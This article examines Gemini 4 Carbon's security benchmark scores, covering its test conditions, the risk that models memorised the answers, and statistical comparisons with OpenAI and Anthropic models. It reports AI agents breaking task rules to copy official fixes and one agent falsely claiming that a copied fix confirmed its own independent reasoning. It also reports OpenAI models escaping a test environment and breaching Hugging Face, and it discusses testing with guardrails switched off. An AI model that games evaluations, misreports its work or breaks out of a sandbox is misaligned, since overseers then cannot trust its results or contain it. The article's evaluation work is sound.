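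A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because the flaw may be harmless or the model may not have been good enough to exploit it. GPT-5.4's five-line script looked harmless until a model found a way to use it. ExploitGym also gives no credit for correctly recognising that a flaw can't be exploited, so Carbon's score doesn't show how far a maintainer could trust Carbon when it reports that a flaw can safely wait.

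Defenders can also use exploits to test their other protections. Running the same attack with a defence on and then off shows whether that defence stops it. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale in their second round of tests, and browser or operating-system developers could do the same to decide which defences to strengthen.

Attackers can use the same skill with very little adjustment. An ExploitGym agent receives only the sort of material that becomes public when a maintainer fixes a flaw, and many computers keep running the old version for weeks or months afterwards. Wang and colleagues warn that AI could make exploits cheaper, allow attacks on more targets and reduce the expertise required. Even a failed attempt may help a skilled attacker who can finish it by hand.

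ExploitGym's cost figures suggest that AI-written exploits could be cheap. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the full benchmark. That is roughly $260 for each of its 120 working exploits, including the cost of failed attempts. Most of those exploits would not have worked against the standard defences, so an exploit for a well-protected system would cost more.

Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, just under six months later. If the two ExploitGym scores are roughly comparable, the prediction came true slightly early, although Google tested Carbon without guardrails.

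Models being tested on ExploitGym have already carried out a real attack. In July, OpenAI was running the benchmark on its own models, without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. According to Decipher, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied packages to the test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

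## What does 71.0% on CWE-bench mean?

A score of 71.0% on CWE-bench means that Carbon repaired the code in about seven out of ten tasks. Each task uses a real open-source project in which the test's designers have planted security flaws. The agent has to find and fix the flaws without being given a diagnosis. Agents get more help in the other two tests. A SEC-bench Pro prompt names the file that contains the flaw, and an ExploitGym task includes an input that triggers it.

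The company Collinear AI (2026) launched the benchmark with 100 tasks on 2 September. A research paper, *CWE-bench* (2026), followed in October. According to the paper, most security tests for AI agents measure attacking skills, and each recent test of defence simplifies the job in some way.

### Many kinds of flaw

The benchmark takes its name from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, started in 2006, of types of software flaw. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* explains that information about a vulnerability tells people where a security problem appeared, while information about the weakness helps explain what allowed it. The badge program's missing length check is a vulnerability. The underlying weakness is copying data without checking its size, which programmers have done in a great many programs.

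At launch, CWE-bench covered 54 types of weakness, a much wider range than SEC-bench Pro, which covers flaws in two JavaScript engines. It also covered every category in the 2025 OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of security risks in web applications. Many web application flaws never cause a crash. A hotel website that shows one guest another guest's bill keeps running, so a test has to check what the website reveals and to whom.

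### One task from start to score

Collinear has outlined one task, which concerns tokens. A token is a code that a website gives a browser after a user logs in, so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anyone who steals a working token can use the account, so the website needs a way to revoke (cancel) tokens.

Suppose the hotel's booking site needs to revoke a receptionist's token when the receptionist logs out, changes password or leaves the job. Different code may run for each event, and the programmers could revoke the token in the first two cases but forget the third. A former receptionist could then keep reading guests' bookings.

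In the real task, some of the faulty code paths were already publicly known, and Collinear had added a new one. The agent received the project's code. It probably also received a threat model (a description of who might attack the program and how), since the October paper's comparison table lists one for CWE-bench. It then had to work out that token revocation was faulty and repair every faulty path.

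Three of the four leading agents fixed the documented paths but missed the new one, so all three scored zero. This scoring is harsh but reasonable, since an attacker needs only one open path.

As with the badge program, the repair also has to keep the site working normally. Revoking every token after every click would protect against stolen tokens but make the site unusable.

### Planted flaws and remembered fixes

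Collinear planted new flaws because models may remember the published fixes for old ones. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), another test of AI repairs, found that about one in four fixes was a developer's patch that the agent had memorised.

The model may still have memorized the rest of the project. Nazneen Rajani, Collinear's chief executive, says that these projects' code is already in the models' training data. A model that had memorized the original code might restore the altered function with little understanding of the flaw. An agent with internet access could download the project's public version and compare it with the altered one.

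Agents do take such shortcuts. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which a Claude Code agent with web search fetched the official fix within its first four actions. Another agent searched the project's history, found an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line. The researchers thought the second agent had behaved reasonably, since a human developer would also have looked there. But a score that includes such copies is a poor measure of how well an agent would repair a flaw that nobody has fixed before.

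### Symptoms and root causes

Even an honest attempt at a repair is hard to grade, because it can remove a symptom without fixing the root cause. In the badge program, the symptom is the crash and the root cause is the missing length check. Suppose the hotel uses the same copying code to print luggage labels. Adding a length check to the badge form would stop the reported crash, but a long name on a luggage label would still overflow the buffer. Adding the check to the shared copying code would fix both.

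A tester who only replays the original 200-letter name on the badge form would pass both patches. Shen, Li and colleagues found that grading this way inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average.

The Northwestern researchers applied a stricter check to AI patches for 112 real flaws from 84 projects, running each patch against the tests that the project's developers had added with the official fix. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61% of the time. Pogorelec illustrates the difference with a flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites. One patch corrected the logic. Another rejected any unusual input, which stopped the crash but also blocked requests that PHP is supposed to handle. Both passed PHP's existing tests, and only the new test written for the fix distinguished them.

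Human reviewers can catch errors that no test covers. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a group at Georgia Tech reviewed 630 AI patches by hand. The patches came from ten combinations of model and agent software, and each combination tried to fix the same 63 crashes in 24 open-source C or Java projects. The flaws were artificial and came from the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

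Each agent received the code, the input that caused the crash and the crash log, and had up to three attempts to write a patch. After each attempt, an automatic check compiled the patched program, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent received the error and could try again.

The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes, or 71%, which matches Carbon's CWE-bench score only by coincidence. About 20% of their patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

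Across all ten combinations, 145 patches passed the checks but were wrong. Some had more than one kind of error.

| Error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | Added a correct check, but also an early exit that skipped later steps |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | Enlarged a buffer when the real fault was a size calculation that was off by one |
| Added too weak a check | 28 | Limited requests for memory, but still allowed huge ones |
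| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 | Trusted a length value that the attacker controls |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 | Restricted a dangerous feature instead of disabling it |
| Disputed | 4 | Reviewers disagreed about whether the patch was correct |

CWE-bench would probably catch more of these errors than Team Atlanta's automatic checks did. The token task shows that its grading can detect an incomplete repair even when the agent has fixed every publicly known path. This grading should also expose many patches that fix only a symptom, if the tests reach the flaw by a second route.

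Changes to normal behaviour, the most common error, are harder to catch because a test can detect a skipped step only if its designers thought to check that step. So some of the repairs behind Carbon's 71.0% are probably wrong, though there is no good way to estimate how many.

Grading can also be too strict. In the Northwestern study, the benchmark counted one agent's correct fix as a failure because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the developers' test file.

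Models do worse on difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities from spring 2026 that had all needed complicated fixes. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known path to the vulnerability and caused no unwanted changes. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the paths, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. The exact rates are uncertain because the two models also graded the patches. Both models are also older than Carbon.

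### From 47% to 71% in eight weeks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the launch results in September, solving 47% of the tasks on a single attempt at its highest reasoning setting. Google reported almost the same score, 47.2%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Eighteen of the 100 tasks were not solved by any model. Eight weeks later, Google announced Carbon's score of 71.0%.

Better models are part of the explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber belongs to Google's cheaper Flash line, while Carbon is a flagship model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 58.0% in Google's October table, 11 points more than Fable 5 scored at launch.

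A score of 71% was also closer to what models could already do in September than the highest score suggested. No model solved more than 47% of the 100 tasks, but 82 were solved by at least one model. If the tasks stayed the same, Carbon could have reached 71% without solving any of the other 18.

But the tasks may have changed. The October paper describes 250 tasks in eight programming languages, covering 185 types of weakness. *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a new version on 3 November, six days after Google announced Carbon. The announcement's subtitle includes "more coverage, quality, and transparency", so the larger set in the paper is probably version 2.

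The transparency probably refers to what Collinear has made public. It had described the launch version as a held-out test, meaning it kept the tasks private so that nobody could train a model on them. It has now published 100 tasks and the records of 4,400 attempts by agents, which outsiders can use to check whether the tasks are fair and the grading is correct. The published tasks will become less useful for testing as they enter training data, but Collinear is keeping the other 150 private.

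Google's table doesn't make clear which version of CWE-bench Carbon was tested on. All five CWE-bench scores in the table are whole percentages, as they would be if each model had tried each of the original 100 tasks once. A single attempt at each of 250 tasks can't produce 71.0%, because 177 successes give 70.8% and 178 give 71.2%.

However, Carbon's 71.0% may come from version 2 of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 has 67.0% in the Carbon table and 67.1% in a later Google DeepMind table labelled "CWE-Bench v2", which could be the same result rounded differently. If so, the rise from 47% to 71.0% compares scores on two different sets of tasks.

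The instructions and scoring could affect the score as much as the tasks do. In the Northwestern study, telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 points, almost as much as the whole rise on CWE-bench. Looser grading could also have a large effect, as the PatchBench results show. Changing the agent software might matter less. Team Atlanta found that it usually changed the result by only a few patches, less than changing the model did.

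It is therefore unclear how much of the 24-point rise came from better models. Someone would have to rerun Fable 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber under the conditions used for Carbon to find out. The comparison with Argon, which scored 68.0% in the same table, is more reliable, but Carbon's lead is small at three points, or three tasks if both models took the 100-task version.

### What Collinear sells

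Collinear has a commercial interest in the skill that CWE-bench measures. It sells training data, reinforcement-learning environments and tests for AI agents to companies that build frontier models. A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of practice tasks with an automatic grader. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the approaches that earned good grades more likely. A CWE-bench task similarly includes a project to repair and a way to grade the result.

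Collinear sells such practice material, so a benchmark that leading models fail is good advertising for the company. Rajani said that Collinear built CWE-bench to speed up progress in cybersecurity, and that the benchmark gives model builders "a trusted signal about what to improve next".

This doesn't make the benchmark wrong, and a company that designs practice tasks may also be good at designing tests. But a developer that trained its model on similar tasks from Collinear could improve the model's CWE-bench score more than its general ability to repair software. Keeping 150 tasks private prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on tasks of the same design. Collinear's launch announcement doesn't name any customers, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any of the models on the leaderboard were trained this way.

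## How were the tests run, and who has checked them?

Google reported all three of Carbon's security scores itself. On 29 October, the day after the announcement, the CWE-bench score also appeared on that benchmark's leaderboard. The other two benchmarks' leaderboards didn't list Carbon. Google's score table omits most of the test conditions, though readers can guess some of them from the numbers and Google's past practice.

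### The test conditions

The table on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page lists only percentages for the security tests. It omits the agent harness, the number of runs, and any limits on time or the amount of text a model could produce.

| | SEC-bench Pro | ExploitGym | CWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon's score | 88.2% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Agent harness | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit | Not stated (90 minutes in the May paper) | Not stated (two hours in the May paper) | Not stated |
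| Number of runs | Not stated, probably several | Not stated | Not stated, possibly one |
| Other missing details | Whether Google used all 183 tasks | Whether the target's defences were on | Which version of the test Google used |
| Likely source of rivals' scores | OpenAI | The rival companies | Collinear |
| Carbon on the test's own leaderboard, 29 October | No | No | Yes |

Google usually puts such details in separate documents. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is a model card, a short account of how a company built and tested a model, and it links to a page on test methods. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index of these cards, *Model cards*, included one for Argon but none for Carbon, which had been generally available for almost two weeks.

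According to the methodology note for the earlier Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind took rival models' scores from the companies that made them, unless otherwise noted. Where no published score existed, it sometimes ran the test itself through the rival's public interface.

Google also seems to have copied published scores for other companies' models in Carbon's results table. The 85.4% it lists for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on SEC-bench Pro matches the score OpenAI published in September. The table has no SEC-bench Pro scores for Anthropic's models, as one would expect if Google was copying published results and found none.

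Rival companies probably also supplied the ExploitGym scores for their own models, because Google could not easily have switched off another company's safety filters, and GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have scored 42.4% with strict filters on. All five models in the table have a CWE-bench score, and Collinear's leaderboard gives the same figures as Google for at least Carbon and Argon. Google may therefore have taken the whole row from Collinear, which would make it the most even comparison of the three.

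A company that tests its own model can choose the harness that suits it best, and that choice can change the scores a great deal. Google's newer table for Gemini 4 Neon gives two sets of results for a coding test called SWE-sweep. With the "provider harness", presumably each company's own, Neon scores 39.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 10.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 8.3%. With a harness called Mini-SWE, Neon scores 12.8%, Opus 3.6% and Sol 11.6%, so Neon's lead over Sol shrinks from about 31 points to about one.

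SWE-sweep isn't a security test, and Team Atlanta found much smaller effects when it changed the harness for repair tasks. But Carbon leads by only three points on CWE-bench and 2.8 points on SEC-bench Pro, so a change of harness could plausibly reverse either lead.

Test conditions are easier to find out when a company works with the benchmark's designers. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview's ExploitGym results in May, which is why outsiders know the time limit and the defence settings.

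### Why Google switched off the guardrails

According to Pogorelec's article on Carbon, Google ran the three security tests without guardrails. This is common in tests of dangerous abilities, because a refusal scores the same as a failure. If Carbon declined to write an exploit it could have written, ExploitGym would record an unsolved task.

In Wang and colleagues' main tests, which ran with OpenAI's filters off, GPT-5.5 produced 120 accepted exploits. With the default filters on and the benchmark's default prompt, the filters blocked every exploit attempt. Anyone who saw only the second result might conclude that GPT-5.5 couldn't write exploits. That result is also weak evidence of how well the filters would hold up against a determined attacker, who would try other prompts.

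A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it could do if its guardrails failed. Some customers also get a version without guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reported for Carbon's predecessor in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. For a defender with such access, the relevant score is the one measured without guardrails.

For everyone else, Carbon's scores are closer to an upper limit. The difference is probably largest on ExploitGym, where every task requires a working attack, and smallest on CWE-bench, where the agent only has to repair code.

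Safeguards also affect the comparison with rivals. OpenAI reduced its safeguards when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench Pro, but Google's table doesn't show which safeguards were active when rival models were tested. If some were still active, part of Carbon's lead would come from the other models' refusals.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Peter Polák checked CWE-bench's leaderboard for the Slovak technology site SmartArena and found Carbon at 71%, ahead of Argon at 68% (*Gemini 4 Carbon má posilniť kyberobranu. Čo skutočne dokazujú jeho rekordné výsledky?*, 2026).

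Polák treats the CWE-bench entry as independent confirmation, which is right if Collinear ran the test itself. If Collinear posted a result that Google had sent, the entry shows only that Collinear found the result believable.

The missing entries are weak evidence against Google. Polák looked only a day after the announcement, and a benchmark's designers may need longer to add a model. ExploitGym's leaderboard would also be hard to compare with Google's figure, because it counts successful exploits and some entries cover only part of the test. A count of 300 could be good or poor, depending on how many of the 898 tasks the model tried.

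Outsiders have confirmed more about Carbon's general ability than about its security skills. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Carbon 59 points on its Intelligence Index, which matches the figure in Google's table. Carbon came first in four of the index's nine tests and was second to Claude Opus 5.5 as a programming agent. These results make it more plausible that Carbon is also good at security work, but a company choosing a model to protect its network would want a more direct test.

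### Remembering the answers

A carefully run test can still give a misleading score if its tasks or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Security benchmarks are especially prone to it because many of their tasks come from publicly fixed software flaws. Open-source projects normally publish the repaired code, and often a discussion of the flaw.

Suppose the badge program's maintainers published their fix two years ago, with a comment explaining that long names had ruined the badges at a dentists' conference. If an agent's patch includes a comment that mentions that conference, the agent remembered the fix rather than working it out from the code.

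Endor Labs found many real cases like this. The company sells software-security tools, so it benefits when people worry about insecure code from AI agents, but its published examples are specific enough for readers to judge. It runs the Agent Security League, a leaderboard that scores agents on coding tasks from real projects. Each agent gets one score for code that works and another for code that passes security tests.

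Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to set a new security record on the leaderboard in spring 2026. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that when Endor Labs inspected the individual solutions, it found that some agents had broken the prompt's rules against searching the web, looking through the project's history for patches or recovering an existing fix by any other method. The company's original checks had missed two of the ways agents did this.

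One was copying from elsewhere in the workspace. In a task on Mako, a Python library for generating web pages, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the library in a folder used for testing. It copied the repaired function character for character, including a comment with the number of the original bug report. It then wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", although Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the agent's record.

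The other was recall from training. Agents reproduced unusual phrasing, occasional typos and comments hundreds of characters long from the official patches. Some included a vulnerability's public identification number, which the task had never mentioned. In one solution for Plone, a website management system, the agent repeated the official fix's comments about which file types a browser may display and which it must always download.

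Endor Labs then checked 17 combinations of model and agent software and confirmed 182 cases of cheating. Of these, 137 (75%) involved recall from training and six involved copying from the workspace. Most of the others involved the project's history or the web.

The audit lowered the security score for Opus 4.8 with Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%. With Cursor, another coding tool, the score fell from 24.7% to 20.7%, which moved that combination from first place to fourth. Compagna attributes most of the changes to cheating, but a few corrections had nothing to do with it. In one task, the old scoring method allowed up to three failed tests, so it accepted a solution that failed two, including the security test.

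Recall may be more common than these figures suggest, because Endor Labs could confirm it only when an agent reproduced distinctive details. If a model recalled the idea behind a fix but wrote it in its own style, the result would look the same as a fix it had worked out itself.

Gemini models had fewer confirmed cases than most Claude models. In Cursor, the audit lists five for Gemini 3.5 Flash and seven for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 23 for Opus 4.8. The audit predates Carbon, though, and a company's newer models can behave differently. In November, Endor Labs removed 63 solutions by Claude Fable 5.2 because the model had recalled the official fix, according to *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. That is more than twice as many cases as any Claude Code combination had in the June audit.

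A remembered fix protects users just as well as an original one, but memory helps much less with the undiscovered flaws that Google wants Carbon to find.

### How exposed each benchmark is

SEC-bench Pro is probably the most exposed of the three to memorisation, because each of its flaws has a public report with a proof of concept. Lee and colleagues keep these reports from the agent, but a model may have memorised them in training, and a memorised script would pass the grading as easily as a new one. Scripts for JavaScript engines are often short, which makes them easier to memorise than a large patch.

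ExploitGym is better protected against memorization, since most of its tasks have no published exploit and its AI judge rejects copies of known exploits. A model might still remember a public discussion of the flaw that helps it plan an attack, but the agent already starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it.

CWE-bench plants flaws in existing code, so the main risk is that a model remembers the original code and restores it. Collinear kept the launch version private, which should have kept its tasks out of Carbon's training data. The newer version has both public and private tasks, and a large difference between a model's scores on the two would be a warning sign.

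If a model does much better on flaws that became public before its training ended than on later ones of similar difficulty, it is probably relying on memory. Google's table combines old and new flaws in a single percentage, so outsiders can't make this comparison for Carbon. Compagna suggests disguising the tasks by renaming parts of the code, reorganising files and changing comments. This would keep the flaw but make the project harder to recognise.

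### Cheating on Terminal-Bench

Google did publish cheating figures for a different test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Carbon tried to cheat on 0.4% of the questions and never succeeded. In both Terminal-Bench and the security tests, an agent can use the command line to search for answers it isn't supposed to have, so the low rate is mildly reassuring about how Carbon behaved in the security tests.

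A low cheating rate is limited evidence that a model earned its score fairly, because a test can count only the cheating that its checks detect. Endor Labs' first set of checks missed most of the cheating the company later confirmed. Recall from training is especially easy to miss because the agent doesn't have to open a forbidden file or visit a website, so a model with a cheating rate of zero could still have gotten part of its score from memory.

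Models may also be more likely to cheat in security tests, where the task is to break into things. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during an ExploitGym run in July. Google tested Carbon's security skills without guardrails, which may have changed its behaviour in other ways. A cheating rate measured on the security tests would be more informative. Google's newer tables list a "cheating adjusted" score for Terminal-Bench 4.1, but the security rows have no such label.

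### A test that neither side can see

Google has tried double-blind evaluation as a possible remedy for contamination. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the test questions and the tester can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

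Normally, either the tester or the developer has to trust the other. If the tester sends its questions to the developer's computers, the developer could keep them and train later models on them. If the developer hands over the model's weights, the tester could leak a valuable trade secret. Contracts and promises not to store the questions reduce the first risk, but the tester still has to trust the developer to honor them.

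The pilot tested a Gemini Flash Lite model, which is much smaller than Carbon, inside a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud service. Google and the owners of the test questions could each check cryptographically that the environment would keep their material private. Google's partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.

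Isaac and colleagues suggest that the method would be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests, whose contents can be sensitive. Collinear could use it to test Google's models on CWE-bench's 150 private tasks without letting Google see the tasks. If Collinear published the result, readers would also know who ran the test.

Double-blind testing would help much less with SEC-bench Pro, because sealing the test environment can't hide flaws that have been public for years. Security tests may also be harder to run this way than tests with short written questions, because Carbon would need to compile and run large programs, and perhaps work for hours, inside the sealed environment. Scores would still not be comparable unless the two sides also agreed on a harness and a time limit and published them.

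## How does Carbon compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models?

Carbon beat every rival that Google listed on all three security tests. Only its lead on ExploitGym is too large to be chance, and an OpenAI model has since caught up with it on SEC-bench Pro. These are the security scores in the October table on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page:

| Test | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
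|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro (triggering flaws) | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | — | — |
| ExploitGym (exploiting flaws) | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% | — |
| CWE-bench (fixing flaws) | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% |

GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are Anthropic's Claude models. Three of the nine cells for these models are empty. Neither Claude model has a score on SEC-bench Pro, so Carbon's first place there is only over GPT-6 Astra.

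Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by only 4.0 points on fixing flaws but by 20.3 on exploiting them, as measured by ExploitGym. Anthropic's training choices may partly explain this. SecurityWeek reports that the previous model in that line, Opus 5, was nearly as good as the more powerful Mythos 5 at spotting vulnerabilities but well behind it at turning them into exploits. Anthropic said this was deliberate. It described Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and said it had avoided training the model directly on offensive ones. If it did the same with Opus 5.5, the ExploitGym gap partly reflects what each company wanted its model to be good at. A team that mainly needs patches would notice much less difference between the two models.

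Carbon doesn't lead everywhere outside security. Constantin points out that GPT-6 Astra beat it on FrontierSWE 2, a software-engineering test, by 65.5% to 61.2%.

### Models missing from the table

Google's table has no column for Anthropic's Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has filters that block some security work. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted users can access it directly.

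Including a score for Mythos 5.1 probably wouldn't have changed first place on ExploitGym. In September, OpenAI had published a score of 30.4% for Fable 5.1 among the GPT-6 Astra results that noze reproduces, but according to a footnote, the score is actually for Mythos. That is lower than the 34.5% Google lists for the newer Opus 5.5 and far below Carbon's 54.8%. Google left the Mythos cell empty even though this score was public, perhaps because it didn't want to use one rival's measurement of another's model.

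The missing Mythos score could matter more on CWE-bench. Fable 5.1 scored 58.0%, the lowest in the row and nine points below Opus 5.5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters block some harmless requests, so the filters may have caused some of the failures by interrupting repairs. A Mythos score would help separate the model's skill from the effect of the filters.

OpenAI's restricted security models are missing too, and they have sometimes done much better than the general models they came from. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The same 13.55-point gain added to GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would be just enough to overtake Carbon.

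That is only a rough guide to what a specialised GPT-6 could do. OpenAI had already switched off its production safeguards for Astra's ExploitGym run, so a specialised version would need additional security training, not just fewer refusals, to score higher on this test.

### Could the leads over GPT-6 Astra be chance?

Carbon solved 71 of the 100 tasks in Collinear's CWE-bench. If Collinear had written a different 100 tasks that were just as hard on average, Carbon might have solved 66 or 75. The standard error measures how much a benchmark score tends to vary between such sets of tasks.

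The difference between two scores has a standard error too. If the first model solves a share p₁ of n tasks and the second solves a share p₂ of another n tasks, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For CWE-bench, the variance of Carbon's score is 0.71 × 0.29 / 100, or about 0.0021, and the variance of Astra's is 0.68 × 0.32 / 100, or about 0.0022. The standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum, about 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. Carbon leads by 3.0 points, less than half a standard error. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real.

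| Test | Tasks | Carbon's lead | Standard error | Chance of a gap this large between equally good models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 183 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points | About 43% |
| CWE-bench | 100 | 3.0 points | 6.5 points | About 64% |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 12.4 points | 2.3 points | Less than one in a million |

The last column includes gaps in either direction. Two equally capable models would fairly often produce gaps as large as those on SEC-bench Pro and CWE-bench. The tests are also too small to rule out Carbon being several points better. With scores like these, CWE-bench would need about 1,900 tasks for a three-point lead to reach two standard errors.

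Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 12.4-point lead on ExploitGym. The calculation assumes that Google ran all 898 tasks from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which it hasn't confirmed, but the lead would still be two standard errors with only about 130 tasks.

The formula also assumes that each model faced its own random set of tasks, but they probably faced the same ones. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If Carbon is no better than Astra, either model is equally likely to have solved each of those tasks.

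Pairing results by task usually makes a comparison more precise, though sometimes only slightly. In the May results for SEC-bench Pro, Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 25 tasks that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 failed, and Claude Code solved 26 that Codex failed. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.7 points with the ordinary formula and 3.9 with the paired one.

A paired comparison of Carbon and Astra requires knowing which tasks each model solved, and Google's table gives only totals. The totals still limit how strong the evidence for Carbon could be. On CWE-bench, the best case for Carbon is that it solved every task Astra solved and three more. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so even then the lead could easily be luck. On SEC-bench Pro, Carbon leads by about five tasks, and five tosses all land the same way one time in 16. That would be suggestive,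 but only if Astra solved no task that Carbon failed, which is unlikely for two models from different companies.

Google may have averaged several runs on SEC-bench Pro. This would reduce the effect of random variation between runs, but the score would still depend on which flaws happened to be included in the test.

### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Google reports the same ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro scores for GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI does. In other cases, published scores for the same model on the same test often differ, and some of the differences are as large as Carbon's leads.

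| Test | Model | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% (Wang and colleagues, May) | 25.95% (OpenAI, June) |
| ExploitBench, June–August flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% (limit of 300 turns) | 11.5% (fewer limits) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% (OpenAI) | 59.1% (Google's table) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% (OpenAI) | 52.0% (Google's table) |

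The first row matters most for judging Carbon. GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score rose 12.6 points from one published result to the next, slightly more than Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra. The two-hour limit in May cut off many of GPT-5.5's attempts, so extra time may account for much of the gain. OpenAI could also have used a different harness or counted successes differently.

Different test conditions could therefore explain some of Carbon's lead on ExploitGym, even though chance could not. They are less likely to explain all of it, because OpenAI tested Astra under generous conditions. In the results that noze reproduces, OpenAI says it removed a six-hour time limit for Astra, though the model worked fast enough that this mattered little. It also reported each model's best score at any level of effort. For conditions to explain the whole lead, Google would have had to give Carbon some other advantage,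 such as a much better harness or looser rules for what counts as an exploit.

Terminal-Bench isn't a security test, but its two rows show roughly how much scores vary when different testers run the same models. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's figures and by 7.1 in Google's table, where the test was apparently run by the independent company Artificial Analysis, judging by the label. Carbon's leads on SEC-bench Pro and CWE-bench are smaller than that five-point difference.

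Anthropic and OpenAI both report that Mythos 5.1 outperforms Opus 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on almost all of its security tests, including ExploitGym, and OpenAI reports scores of 30.4% for Mythos 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI gives no SEC-bench Pro score for any Claude model.

Each company also chooses which tests to publish. OpenAI reported several for GPT-6 Astra that have no row in Google's table for Carbon:

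- ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.
- A newer ExploitBench set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, which OpenAI built in case older flaws had leaked into training data. Astra scored 39.0%. Some of these flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so 100% may be out of reach.
- SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

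Astra found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the second of these tests. Carbon might do as well or better on all three, but Google's table doesn't show whether it would, because the table compares the models only on tests that Google selected.

Very high scores also make models harder to compare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a case from the spring, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview looked similar on security benchmarks that both had nearly solved. The harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym then showed a large gap in their ability to write exploits. SEC-bench Pro may be reaching the same stage, because Carbon and Astra together fail so few of its tasks that it leaves little room for a clear difference between them. ExploitGym still has plenty of room.

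### Tests by other organisations

An outside test that ran all the models the same way would avoid most of these problems. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) comes closest, since it uses one simple harness, mini-swe-agent, for every model. In 60 of its tasks, the agent gets a program's source code, with no description of the flaw, and must write a file that makes the program crash. In the other 56, it gets such a file and the crash report and must repair the code.

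The CyberBench table of 5 November doesn't include Carbon, which went on general release five days later. Argon came third.

| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wonder | 80.36% | $3.66 |
| 2 | GPT-6 Sol | 77.98% | $1.34 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 77.86% | $5.11 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | 74.58% | $4.17 |
| 22 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.42% | $4.01 |
| 40 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.36% | $2.85 |
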